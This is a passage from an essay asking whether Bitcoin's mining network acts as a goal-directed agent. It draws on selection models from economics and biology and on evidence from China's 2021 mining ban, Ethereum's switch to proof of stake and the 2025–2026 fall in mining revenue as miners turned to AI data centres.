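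Budish also describes an extreme case in which the electricity would not protect the ledger at all, because the attacker recovers her costs by collecting the block rewards in her own version of the ledger. In the example, about 20 rewards of $200,000 each would repay the whole $4 million. This assumes that her costs are no higher than other miners', the difficulty does not change and the price of a coin does not fall. Budish considers these conditions unrealistic, but if they held, honest miners would still use just as much electricity.

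The difficulty adjustment, the protocol's one clear feedback loop, also fails the causal test. If raising the difficulty made blocks arrive faster, the software would still raise it whenever blocks came too quickly, making the problem worse each time, like the thermostat in the rewired house.

A miner, by contrast, passes both parts of the test, because she stops hashing if hashes no longer earn coins or if coins lose their value. Claim (c) is therefore still true of miners, but the causal test gives no reason to think it is true of the network.

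### Including the people who can change the rules

The thermostat passed when its designers were counted as part of the system. Supporters of the third view can likewise count Bitcoin's developers, miners and coin owners as part of the network, since these groups can change what it pays for if they agree on new software.

In the autumn of 2022, the Ethereum community replaced proof of work with proof of stake, which relies on deposited coins. Budish notes that one reason for such a change is to reduce environmental damage. In a broad sense, Ethereum's electricity use had been a means to security, and people stopped paying for the computation once they had another way to secure the ledger.

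Bitcoin's users could also respond to an attack. Budish quotes Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, pointing out that users of a proof-of-work network can switch to a different kind of puzzle after a successful attack, which would make the attacker's specialised chips useless. Buterin thought this would work only once, because the next attacker could use ordinary hardware that another switch would not disable. Even so, a system that changes its own rules to defeat an attacker has a much better claim to agency than one that only pays for hashes.

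The result of the causal test therefore depends on whether the rules count as a fixed background or as something the system can change. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a general version of this problem. Kenton and colleagues rely on a separate set of variables, called mechanisms, to describe how each part of a system responds to the others, but they do not define what makes something a mechanism. A modeller can draw the same situation with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The later paper proposes a measure that does not need mechanism variables.

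With Bitcoin, the wider boundary includes many people who already have goals. They change the rules to keep their savings safe, protect a business or cut pollution. Treating them and the software as one agent may be a convenient way to describe what they do when they agree, but it does not identify a goal beyond what each of them wants.

The subgoals have the same explanation. Miners bought custom chips because these produced more hashes for the same power bill, and would have bought them even if the chips had done nothing for security. They used stranded gas because it was cheap. Lobbying is different, since the companies that opposed the MiCA clause did want proof of work to survive in Europe, but they wanted this because their income depended on it. A fishing fleet may campaign to keep its harbour open for the same reason, and that doesn't imply that the harbour has goals.

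The fact that firms did the lobbying doesn't rule out the network being an agent. A person's cells do everything that the person does, and the person is still an agent. A firm can also pass the causal test, even though it consists of people with their own goals. A mining company has managers who make plans, and it has machines and money to carry them out. The Bitcoin network has no such managers or resources. The machines belong to their owners, new coins go straight to miners, and the protocol keeps no reserve that it could spend on defence. Alsindi talks of desire but likewise concludes that the system is not truly autonomous and that people defend it because of money and ideology.

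Unlike Bitcoin, the system of government that Merkle proposed would choose actions because of their expected effects. Every year, citizens would rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 1, and traders would bet on the future average of these ratings. Each proposed law would have two markets, one for what happens if it passes and one for what happens if it does not. If the forecast in the first market stayed higher for a week, the law would take effect. The system would therefore choose differently if traders expected different effects. If Bitcoin set its block reward in a similar way, and raised it whenever traders expected an attack, electricity would become a means to the network's survival, even if every miner still cared only about profit.

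## Do the participants need goals?

All the explanations so far have relied on miners who want to make money. They leave open claim (b), that a total can grow even if no participant has goals. To test this claim, we have to model miners without goals or look at organisms that never had any.

### Mines that only reinvest

Suppose every mine follows a fixed rule. Whatever money remains after the bills buys more machines, and if revenue does not cover the bills, the mine sells machines to make up the difference. Nobody forecasts anything or compares alternatives. As before, R is the block reward and c is the cost of running one unit of capacity for one block. Let xᵢ be the capacity of mine i, and X the capacity of all the mines together. Each unit earns R/X and costs c, so a mine's growth is proportional to its size:

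dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(R/X − c)

The price of machines affects how fast this happens but not where it ends, so the formula leaves it out. Adding up all the mines gives

dX/dt = R − cX

and the solution, for a starting capacity of X₀, is

X(t) = R/c + (X₀ − R/c)e^(−ct)

The second term approaches zero, so total capacity tends to R/c, the same as under free entry. With a reward of $200,000 and a cost of $10 per unit, capacity ends up at 20,000 units. A network of 10,000 units earns $20 per unit and grows to that level, while a network of 40,000 earns $5 per unit and shrinks to it.

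In a closed group of miners, having goals lowers spending. By the earlier contest formula, two profit-maximizing miners together spend half the reward, while two mines that follow the fixed rule spend all of it. A rule-following mine with no rivals would still grow to 20,000 units, whereas a monopolist who wanted profit would need only a laptop.

If costs differ, each mine has its own cᵢ, and the ratio between two mines changes at a rate that depends only on their costs:

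d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = cⱼ − cᵢ

Suppose half the capacity costs $10 per unit and half costs $12. The average cost is $11, which would balance the reward at about 18,200 units. But at that size each unit earns $11, so the cheap mines are still growing and the expensive ones are shrinking. The average cost keeps falling, at a rate equal to the variance of costs across the network, and total capacity rises towards 20,000 units. The industry becomes cheaper to run even though no mine reduces its own costs.

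The counterfactual test suggests that "reinvest earnings" is not itself a goal. If the software began paying every mine the same amount regardless of size, an owner who wanted money would stop buying machines, but a mine on the fixed rule would keep buying them for no return. Such a mine fails the test, as the rewired thermostat did. Whoever wrote the rule probably had a goal, but selection can also make such a rule common. If some mines pay a fifth of their revenue to their owners and the rest reinvest everything, the mines that reinvest everything will drive earnings down to $10 per unit. The others will then keep only $8 of that and shrink.

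Something still has to turn earnings into capacity. Bacteria physically turn food into more bacteria, but to turn coins into machines, a person or a program has to order the machines and somebody has to agree to sell them.

### Selection among firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could explain much of what firms do without assuming that they maximize profit. A firm that faces an uncertain future can't simply choose the most profitable action, because each action could lead to many different profits, and the action with the highest average profit may also carry a greater risk of ruin. But firms that make a profit, through skill or luck, survive, while firms that lose money disappear.

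In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, the travellers stranded there can drive again and those on the first road run out, so the traffic shifts although no traveller has changed course.

In another example, wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the average firm still ends up with fewer workers per machine. Alchian concludes that individual motivation and foresight are sufficient for such a change but not necessary. He does not deny that people act with a purpose. Real firms also copy successful rivals, which he compares to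 heredity in biology.

As in the wage example, a fall in the network's electricity use after power prices rise doesn't show that any miner responded to the price, because the least efficient miners may have gone bankrupt. The evidence is stronger when a firm changes its own behaviour and stays in business, as firms in the Cambridge survey did when they turned machines off in 2023.

Long survival is weak evidence of good planning too. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old mining company may also have survived by luck, especially if many others started at the same time.

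The Chicago travellers show selection but not resource acquisition, because the travellers on the right road never multiply. The survivors have to expand for total resources to grow, as happens in Alchian's example of a plant beside a building. Leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster, so the plant spreads towards the sunny side.

Gary Becker made a similar argument about consumers in 1962. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) describes his model, in which consumers choose at random among all the combinations of goods that use up their whole budget. Someone with $100 can buy between 0 and 10 units of a good that costs $10, and will buy 5 on average. If the price doubles, she can buy at most 5, and the average falls to 2.5. Individual shoppers may still buy more when the price goes up. *Is individual rationality essential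 to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) explains that in a large group these random differences mostly cancel out, and total demand falls as if people had reacted sensibly.

The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not removed rationality. He pointed out that Becker's consumers take prices as given, but somebody has to change the prices (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). According to a summary on the economics website Econlib, Kirzner therefore held that a market can reach equilibrium only if at least some participants act purposefully.

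His objection doesn't apply to every part of mining. Nobody sets R/X, the amount each unit of capacity earns. If capacity doubles, each unit's share halves by arithmetic. The objection does apply to the prices of coins and electricity, because people set those.

### Traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how much of a market's performance depends on the traders. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers can announce prices at any time and a trade happens when a bid and an offer meet. The traders were twelve simple programs, six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a cost for every unit it could sell.

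*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) describes the two versions. In the first, every bid and offer was a random number between 0 and 200. In the second, buyers bid a random amount between 0 and the unit's value, and sellers asked for a random price between the unit's cost and 200, so nobody could trade at a loss. The programs had no memory and did not learn. For comparison, 13 people traded in a parallel experiment.

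Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the maximum possible. The unconstrained programs averaged 78.3%. The programs that could not trade at a loss averaged 98.7%, and the people averaged 97.6%.

Avoiding losses isn't enough to explain such a high figure. In Tubaro's example, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is highest, at 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7 and so on, nobody loses but the total gain is only 5. The auction makes this less likely because only the highest bid counts, and a random bid between 0 and 10 is usually higher than one between 0 and 2.

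Random traders can also reproduce behaviour that looks strategic. Price ceilings affect human markets even when they are too high to block the normal price, and economists had assumed this was because traders adjusted their strategies. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that random traders reproduced five of the seven known effects of such price controls in later simulations by Gode and Sunder.

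However, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more units for sale than anyone wants. Sellers who wanted customers would undercut one another until the price was close to 50. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 and often ask for much more, so the average price stays too high. Cliff and Bruten came closer to human results with traders that aimed for a profit margin and adjusted it in response to recent bids and trades, which brings back something like a goal.

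Gjerstad and Shachat found in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that prices did not really settle in the original model either. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random traders in their simulations, compared with 1.70 for people. The fluctuations narrow during a period because the most valuable units tend to trade first and leave the market. Duffy describes an experiment in which researchers replaced these units after every trade. Prices among random traders then showed no tendency to settle, but people still found the equilibrium.

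The more basic dispute is about the rule against losses. Gode and Sunder treated it as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no market could impose it, because the organizers would have to find out how much each buyer privately valued the goods and confiscate any money she had beyond that. They conclude that the rule is a form of individual rationality built into the traders. Tubaro agrees that the traders have more than zero intelligence, but notes that they only avoid losses and never look for the best deal. Since the rule accounts for the whole improvement from 78.3% to 98.7%, the experiment shows that traders in this kind of market need very little rationality, but not that they need none.

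Reinvesting mines are less exposed to this objection. A mine's main cost is a power bill in dollars, and the power company doesn't need to know the owner's goals to disconnect a mine over an unpaid bill. Unprofitable mines may be slow to close, since a rich owner can run one at a loss for years, but this process doesn't require the owner to be rational.

The auction experiments provide little evidence about growth, because traders began each period with the same values and costs regardless of earlier earnings. If miners picked their capacity at random every day, regardless of past profits, total capacity would stay around the same average whether the reward was $200,000 or $2 million. Sunder (2023) writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that some market outcomes are robust to differences in trader intelligence while others are sensitive to them. Without intelligent miners, mining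 capacity can follow the reward only if miners' earnings affect how much capacity they can run.

### Roots and trunks

Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, ran the soybean experiment mentioned earlier. Plants either had their own soil or grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients. The plants that shared grew 85% more root, but their total weight was no different. They made up for the extra root by producing less seed:

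| | Own soil | Shared soil |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight per seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed per plant (the product) | 3.34 g | 2.57 g |

The model behind the experiment closely resembles the mining contest. As *Root tragedy of the commons* (2022) presents it, a plant's net gain is its share of the nutrients minus the cost of its roots:

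Gᵢ = (uᵢ/x) × H(x) − C(uᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the plant's own root density, x is the density of all the roots in the soil, H(x) is the total nutrients they take up, and C is the cost of growing roots. H levels off as roots fill the soil, and after that extra roots mostly take nutrients from neighbours. In the model, the net gain per plant is 0.340 when each plant has its own soil, 0.233 when two share and 0.203 when ten share, with the same amount of soil per plant in all three cases.

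This can happen without the plants recognizing a competitor, as long as each one keeps growing roots while an extra root brings in more resources than it uses. *Root tragedy of the commons* argues that even a species that had evolved without neighbours for millions of years would overproduce roots if it gained neighbours, because they change the supply of nutrients. It cites a later experiment in which soybeans did not respond to their neighbours when a permeable mesh kept each plant to its own soil but let chemical signals through.

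Critics objected that a plant sharing a pot could spread its roots through twice as much soil as one growing alone, and that plants may grow more root just because they have more room. *Root tragedy of the commons* defends the design on the grounds that plants growing alone show the best amount of root for a given volume of soil. This assumes that plants without competitors forage efficiently. But even if the extra room triggered the root growth, the paired plants produced 23% less seed from the same amount of soil per plant. The objection therefore bears more on why they grew the extra roots than on whether growing them was wasteful.

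The effect isn't universal. O'Brien (2009), one of Gersani's co-authors, puts the usual seed loss at 20–30% for crops such as soybeans and peas. But *Effects of intra-variety root competition and soil fertility* found no notable loss in wheat, except a small one in the variety Monkhead, and the size of the effect depended on the soil.

Soybeans are a slightly awkward example for claim (b), because each plant adjusts its roots to the soil during its own life. Gersani and colleagues suggest that plants may have more in common with animals in their "non-cognitive behaviours" than biologists had thought. A soybean might pass a generous reading of the counterfactual test. Trees that grow tall trunks are a clearer example, to the extent that evolution has fixed the strategy in advance.

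The race for light described earlier might stop when growing taller no longer increases the seed a tree produces. As a made-up example, suppose that being a metre taller than its neighbour gives a tree enough extra light to produce 10 more units of seed. Growing the first metre of trunk reduces its seed by 1 unit, the second by 2, and so on. Taller variants keep spreading until the trees are nine metres tall, because growing a tenth metre would lose a tree as much seed as it gained. By then each tree has given up 45 units of seed to grow its trunk.

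Plant breeders have partly reversed this competition by changing what selection rewards. The dwarf cereals that contributed to the Green Revolution, the large rise in crop yields in the twentieth century, compete less well for light than tall varieties, according to *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition*. A tall plant in a field of dwarf wheat would still shade its neighbours, but breeders select for yield, so the crop wastes fewer resources on stems.

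### Colonists at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to space colonization. In his model, ships land at stars or other "oases", grow colonies there and launch more ships. Nobody can enforce ownership of empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. If colonists differ in what they value and are free to act on it, the frontier eventually belongs to the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever most of the first colonists wanted.

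If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches on average for one seed to survive the journey, the colony has N/A successors. Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T the time between them. The leading edge then moves at

the highest possible x/T, provided that N/A ≥ 1

If N/A were 2, some colonists could leave earlier or fly further, with fewer of their seeds surviving, and still replace themselves while pulling ahead of everyone else. This remains possible until N/A has fallen to 1. At a stable frontier, a colony that launches a million seeds therefore leaves one successor on average. Competition for speed uses up the frontier colonies' growth, much as free entry uses up the miners' profits.

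The colonists in Hanson's model have goals. They choose when to leave, how fast to fly and how well to protect their ships, and selection only determines which preferences are common at the frontier. The model therefore gives less support to claim (b) than to the view that competition matters more than who the competitors are.

Selection also needs time to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson assumes short journeys, and therefore many generations. If ships crossed long distances, selection would have only a few generations to act on. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) himself makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Colonists who could enforce a shared rule about empty stars might never race to claim them.

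### What the prize depends on

In the mining model we can remove one feature at a time. If the reward is zero, total capacity shrinks until nothing is left. If mines don't put their earnings into machines, or lose machines when they can't pay, capacity stays where it started. Removing the rivalry has the opposite effect. Suppose each unit earns a fixed amount r however many others there are. Then

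dX/dt = (r − c)X

and, if r is greater than c, capacity grows without limit. Rivalry over a fixed reward therefore puts a ceiling on growth. The participants can supply both the rivalry and the feedback without having any goals.

Mining differs from plant growth because its reward is useful only if people value it. Sunlight helps a tree grow regardless, but a mining operation can't pay its power bill from the block reward unless somebody buys the coins or accepts them as payment.

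If those buyers chose at random, like Becker's consumers, they could still support some mining, but random choice cannot explain why people pay so much for Bitcoin in particular, or why it had no market price for its first eighteen months. A thousand people with $100 each, choosing at random between coins and other goods, would spend about $50,000 on coins. They would spend just as much on a worthless copy of Bitcoin if that were on offer instead.

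Goals may explain less about how high the price goes. Duffy describes simulations in which traders acted nearly at random, but based their prices partly on those of the previous period. They produced bubbles and crashes much like those in experiments with people. The asset still paid dividends, so somebody outside the market was supplying the reward.

Claim (b) therefore holds for the forest and, with some doubt, for the soybeans. It could hold for miners, but not for everyone the mining network depends on. Mines that only reinvested their earnings could use as much electricity as mines run for profit, as long as other people wanted the coins and suppliers wanted to be paid.

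## What happened when mining networks were disturbed

A mining network needs people to run machines and something valuable to pay them with. Since 2021, three large disturbances have affected one or the other. China closed the mines in its territory, the Ethereum network stopped paying miners, and in 2025 and 2026 the price of bitcoin fell while AI companies were bidding for the same electricity. Each event is a rough test of what sustains mining's energy use, although other things changed at the same time.

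### China's ban, 2021

In September 2019, about three-quarters of the Bitcoin network's computing power was in China, according to a map of mining locations published by Cambridge researchers. China's share was still nearly half in April 2021. On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's State Council announced a crackdown, and over the following weeks Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions ordered mines to close. The central government extended the ban to the whole country in September.

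The ban didn't change the reward, so all three views predict a recovery. If competition for a reward is enough to drive growth, capacity should return to about R/c, or a little less if power costs more at the new sites. If profit-seeking owners drive the growth, owners who lost their sites should look for new ones, and owners elsewhere should expand. If the network is an agent, it should replace what it lost, as Merkle expected it to do even after a nuclear war. The ban can show whether the electricity use depended on the particular people who were mining, but not which view is right.

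Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell 45%, from 25.05 trillion in mid-May to 13.67 trillion on 17 July. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) cites an estimate that half of the world's Bitcoin computing power went offline within weeks. In late June, blocks were arriving almost 14 minutes apart. The 27.9% cut in difficulty on 3 July was the largest in Bitcoin's history.

These cuts helped everyone still mining. With the difficulty 45% lower, a machine mined 1.83 times as many coins as before. The coin price fell from about $50,000 to about $32,000 over the same two months, but the machine's output was still worth about 17% more in dollars (1.83 × 0.64 ≈ 1.17).

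Miners elsewhere expanded, and many Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad. Between April and August, the United States' share of the network rose from 17% to 35% and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Part of the increase came simply from China's share disappearing, which raised every other country's. Kazakhstan soon ran short of electricity, and in January 2022 it cut off its miners too. The difficulty passed its old peak that same month, after 253 days below it according to EconoTimes. By December 2025, the hash rate was about ten times its 2020 level, according to VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025).

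Some of the Chinese miners had never stopped. The Cambridge researchers infer where miners are from the internet addresses they use to connect to certain pools. On this measure, China's share of the network was zero in July and August 2021 but 22% in September. It was still 21% in January 2022, second only to the United States. Nobody could have built a fifth of the network in a month during a ban. The researchers concluded that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign addresses to hide their location until they felt safer.

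The ban was a smaller disturbance than it first appeared, because it took away sites and power contracts but left most of the machines and their owners. A ban in every country at once would be a harder test. Bitcoin's price also complicates the result, because it reached about $69,000 in November 2021 and encouraged miners to order more machines, although it had fallen to around $40,000 by the time the difficulty set its new record. Mining had also been growing before the ban, so a return to the old peak doesn't mean the network had caught up with where it would have been without the ban.

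The moves abroad are also evidence about the miners' goals. If mines had only reinvested their earnings, those in other countries would have grown once the difficulty fell, but mines in China would have stood idle. Miners who shipped their machines to Texas expected to earn more there.

### Ethereum's switch to proof of stake, 2022

Ethereum, the network with the second most valuable cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, also used proof of work until September 2022, and most of its miners used graphics cards. Since then it has used **proof of stake**, in which people secure the ledger by depositing at least 32 coins and running an ordinary computer. Every 12 seconds, the software picks a depositor at random to propose the next block, and other depositors vote on it. Larger deposits bring more turns and more rewards. A depositor who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of the deposit, so an attacker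 has to risk coins instead of buying electricity.

The switch, known as the Merge, took place on 15 September 2022. Miners had been receiving about 13,000 new coins a day, worth roughly $20 million. From then on they received nothing, and depositors received about 1,700 coins a day.

If competition for a reward is enough, electricity use should collapse after the switch, and people should start accumulating deposits instead. Profit-seeking owners should also move their machines to the next most profitable use. The third view's prediction depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. A mining network that wanted to keep consuming energy should resist the switch, but a larger agent that included the developers and coin owners should willingly give up electricity it no longer needed.

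Electricity use collapsed immediately. In a report for the Ethereum software company ConsenSys, the Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute estimated that it fell by 99.988%, from about 23 terawatt-hours a year to 2.6 gigawatt-hours. Alex de Vries, who runs Digiconomist, estimated a fall of 99.84% to 99.9996%, a range that reflects uncertainty about which machines people had been using. Deposits grew, as the first view predicts, and had more than doubled by early 2024. Part of that growth probably came from a change in April 2023 that let depositors withdraw their coins for the first time.

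#### Who made the decision

Ethereum's developers had planned the switch since before the network started in 2015. They included a "difficulty bomb", code that would gradually make mining so slow that anyone who wanted to stay with proof of work would need new software. From December 2020 they ran a proof-of-stake system alongside the old one, and in August 2022 they settled the timing of the switch in public online meetings. Everybody who ran Ethereum's software chose whether to install the new version, but coin owners never held a formal vote.

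Some large companies had more influence than ordinary users. Tether and Circle issue tokens that they promise to exchange for dollars, and people held tens of billions of dollars' worth of these tokens on Ethereum. Both companies announced that they would support only the proof-of-stake version, so the copies of their tokens on any rival version would be worthless.

#### What the miners did

Some miners kept running the old rules under the name EthereumPoW. Anyone who owned a coin on Ethereum automatically got one on the new network. But EthereumPoW never attracted more than about a tenth of Ethereum's former computing power, and within days its coin sold for around 1% of the price of Ethereum's, or less. The miners had the machines and software to run a full copy of the old network, but they couldn't create demand for its coins.

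Other miners switched to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot that still used proof of work. On the day of the Merge, its hash rate rose from roughly 60 trillion hashes per second to about 300 trillion, compared with about 870 trillion on Ethereum shortly before. Ethereum Classic paid miners only about $600,000 a day, or 3% of what Ethereum had paid. That was far too little to support so many machines, and within weeks miners had withdrawn about half of its computing power. Worldwide electricity use fell less at first than Ethereum's did, because roughly a third of the old capacity was still running on these two networks.

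Graphics cards can also run games and some AI programs, so their owners had alternatives that Bitcoin miners lack. Many sold their cards second-hand. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum mining business, had already started renting out computing power. It is now a large AI cloud company, though it relies mostly on newer chips made for data centres.

The Merge is a stronger test than China's ban because Ethereum's price changed much less than the miners' income. But the Merge changed more than the reward. The new software also rejected miners' blocks, so enthusiasts willing to mine for nothing couldn't continue on the main network. Miners had known about the plan for years and had reason to stop investing in advance. Cryptocurrency prices had also been falling for most of 2022, which made moving to another coin less attractive.

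The result counts against the idea that the mining network itself was an agent with an interest in electricity, because its defenders, the miners, preserved only a small remnant. The result fits the idea of a larger agent better, but the developers and coin owners had talked for years about cutting pollution and making the network more secure, so their own goals already explain the change.

### A smaller reward and a rival bid for power, 2025–2026

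The price of bitcoin rose above $120,000 in October 2025, and mining difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on the 29th. The price then fell. By 22 November, a petahash per second of computing power was earning less than $35 a day, then a record low, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Record Low as Network Hashrate Shows Early Signs* (2025). Those earnings fell to a new low of under $32 a day in February 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Hits Record Low as BTC Falls Below $70,000* (2026).

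On the first view, a smaller reward should shrink the network, with a delay because owners keep running machines they have already paid for. On the second view, owners should also compare mining with other uses for their sites, and some should leave even though mining still covers its costs. An agent that wanted to survive should try to keep its miners, especially when it still had more than $800 billion worth of coins to protect.

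The difficulty did fall, reaching 124.93 trillion in mid-June 2026, about 20% below the peak. The last step was a cut of 10.09%. Since then it has moved up and down with no clear trend:

| Date | Price of a coin | New coins per block, in dollars | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | about $110,000 | about $344,000 | 155.97 trillion |
| Late July 2026 | about $63,100 | about $197,000 | 126.23 trillion |
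| 29 October 2026 | $81,287 | about $254,000 | 148.36 trillion |
| 14 November 2026 | $64,115 | about $200,000 | 134.82 trillion |
| 27 November 2026 | $59,864 | about $187,000 | 145.09 trillion |

The difficulty rose when the price recovered in the autumn and fell by 9.13% in mid-November after the price had dropped again. It then rose by 7.61% even though the price was still falling. Over the period in the table, the reward fell by 46% and the difficulty by only 7%. If the reward alone determined the hash rate, the difficulty should have fallen much further.

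Better machines account for some of the gap, because they let electricity use fall more than the hash rate. In late November 2026, the hash rate was about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics firm Glassnode in 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). That was its first annual decline since China's ban. If the energy needed per hash also fell by 24%, as it did in the year to June 2024, electricity use would have fallen by about 30% (0.92 × 0.76 ≈ 0.70). The true figure could be quite different, because miners who are short of money buy fewer new machines but also retire their least efficient ones first.

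Chance makes the short-term changes hard to interpret too. The time needed to find 2,016 blocks has a standard deviation of about 2.2% (1/√2,016) even if nobody adds or removes a machine. Chance alone would rarely produce a cut of 9.13%, but it could explain part of the rise that followed. Estimates based on a few days are much less reliable. On 26 November, the network went more than 98 minutes without a block, which can happen without any miner switching off.

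Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin's Mining Difficulty Is Set for a 6.4% Drop*, considered whether the cryptocurrency exchange Binance closing its mining pool on the 10th was another possible cause of the November cut. But that pool found fewer than 1% of blocks, and its members could send their computing power to another pool. Daodu also pointed out that most of the expected cut would only reverse the 5.5% increase in late October. The difficulty doesn't show who switched off or why, as NewsBTC notes, and miners also pause when electricity is scarce or expensive.

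#### Large miners turn to AI

In mid-2024, the firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey were using 98% of their power capacity for Bitcoin. Two years later, several of the largest miners were leaving the business. AI companies needed sites with large existing grid connections, and miners owned many of them. Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed AI data centre contracts worth billions of dollars, and Hut 8's total $26.6 billion, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. Core Scientific plans to stop mining for itself by 31 December 2026. EconoTimes reports that Keel Infrastructure stopped mining at its American sites in the second quarter but continues in Québec, where it needs regulators' approval to convert a site.

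Investors liked the change. Shares in a group of mining companies rose 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell 17%. Publicly listed miners also sold more than 32,000 of their bitcoins in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025. Riot Platforms sold 3,778 and mined 1,473.

The decisions to sign AI contracts are better evidence of goals than anything in China's ban or the Merge. A mine that only reinvests shrinks when it can't pay its bills, but it doesn't close to make way for a more profitable business. The companies that signed these contracts compared two uses of the same electricity and chose the one they expected to be more profitable.

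The competing offer also changes the free-entry formula. If an owner could make a profit of a by using a unit's share of the site for AI, mining has to earn a on top of its cost c, and the network settles at

H = R/(c + a)

Suppose the reward falls from $200,000 to $150,000 per block and a unit costs $10. Without the AI offer, the network shrinks from 20,000 units to 15,000. If every owner can make $5 per unit from AI instead, it shrinks to 10,000. But most owners don't receive such an offer. AI customers usually want fast internet, more elaborate cooling and power that is almost never interrupted, whereas a Bitcoin mine can work in a shed beside a remote gas well and switch off for an afternoon. For the owner of such a mine, a is zero. If enough of these owners can get equally cheap power, they add machines until the network is back to 15,000 units. AI would then change who mines but have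 little effect on how much electricity mining uses.

Data from the autumn of 2026 give this some support. The 30-day average hash rate was close to 1.1 zettahashes (1,100 exahashes) per second in late October, about 13% higher than in July, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). If some of the largest companies were running fewer machines, other miners must have more than made up for them. Bitcoin chips can't run AI models, so a company that converts a site has to move, sell or scrap its machines. Smaller operators with cheap power are the obvious buyers. In the 2024 survey, the Cambridge centre expected 86.9% of retired hardware to be reused or recycled. But the evidence that smaller operators took over the machines is indirect, since the hash rate doesn't identify owners. The recovery also followed a nearly 30% rise in bitcoin's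 price, which could have brought idle machines back even if the large companies had stayed.

#### The price fall of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. The next day bitcoin fell below $51,000, its lowest price since August 2024 (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Euronews' *Bitcoin plunges to two-year low after NSA warns AI discoveries threaten cryptography* (2026) linked the fall to the warning. Early on 5 December the price was $44,586, down almost 14% in a day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bitcoin Slips Below $50,000 as Crypto Selling Extends Decline*).

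Miners' daily revenue per petahash fell by 27%, from $25.93 on 29 November to $19.04 on 6 December, according to Belov. The expected difficulty cut of 6.59% would raise it to only about $20.40. The older S19K Pro needs about $27.60 to cover its electricity costs at five cents per kilowatt-hour, so difficulty would have to fall by about 31% for that machine to break even on electricity at the same coin price.

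Even fairly recent machines were close to the point where revenue no longer covered electricity. VanEck calculated that the S19 XP, a 2022 model, could cover electricity at up to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2024 and 7.7 cents a year later. At the revenue of 6 December 2026, it could cover only about 3.7 cents, less than the 4.5 cents the median miner in the Cambridge survey paid.

Fear for the network's survival caused the fall and cut the payment for protecting the ledger, which counts against the view that the network is an agent defending itself. But the test is imperfect, because stopping someone who could forge the digital signatures on payments would take new software, not extra hashing. Tangermann quotes an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein who saw the price as a bet on whether developers would upgrade Bitcoin in time. Before the agency's warning, the exchange Coinbase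 said that Anthropic's research did not break the signatures Bitcoin uses today.

### Losing miners and losing the reward

China's ban removed a larger share of the network than the slump of 2025 and 2026, but the effects of the slump have lasted longer. Mining difficulty fell by 45% after the ban and passed its old peak in 253 days. In the slump it had fallen by as much as 20%, and by 6 December 2026 it had been below its peak for 403 days. Difficulty also took 364 days to recover after bitcoin lost 95% of its value in 2011. When the price collapsed in 2018, difficulty didn't set a new record until mid-2019, after the price had more than doubled from its low.

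Three or four episodes are too few to establish a general rule, and price changes affected all of them. Counting days is also a crude comparison, because the network grew faster in its early years and would have recovered from any setback sooner. The mechanism is more persuasive than the count. When miners leave, the remaining machines earn more, which attracts replacements. A fall in the reward makes every machine earn less, and the difficulty adjustment doesn't restore the reward. On Ethereum, where miners' reward fell to zero, nearly all the electricity use ended on the same day.

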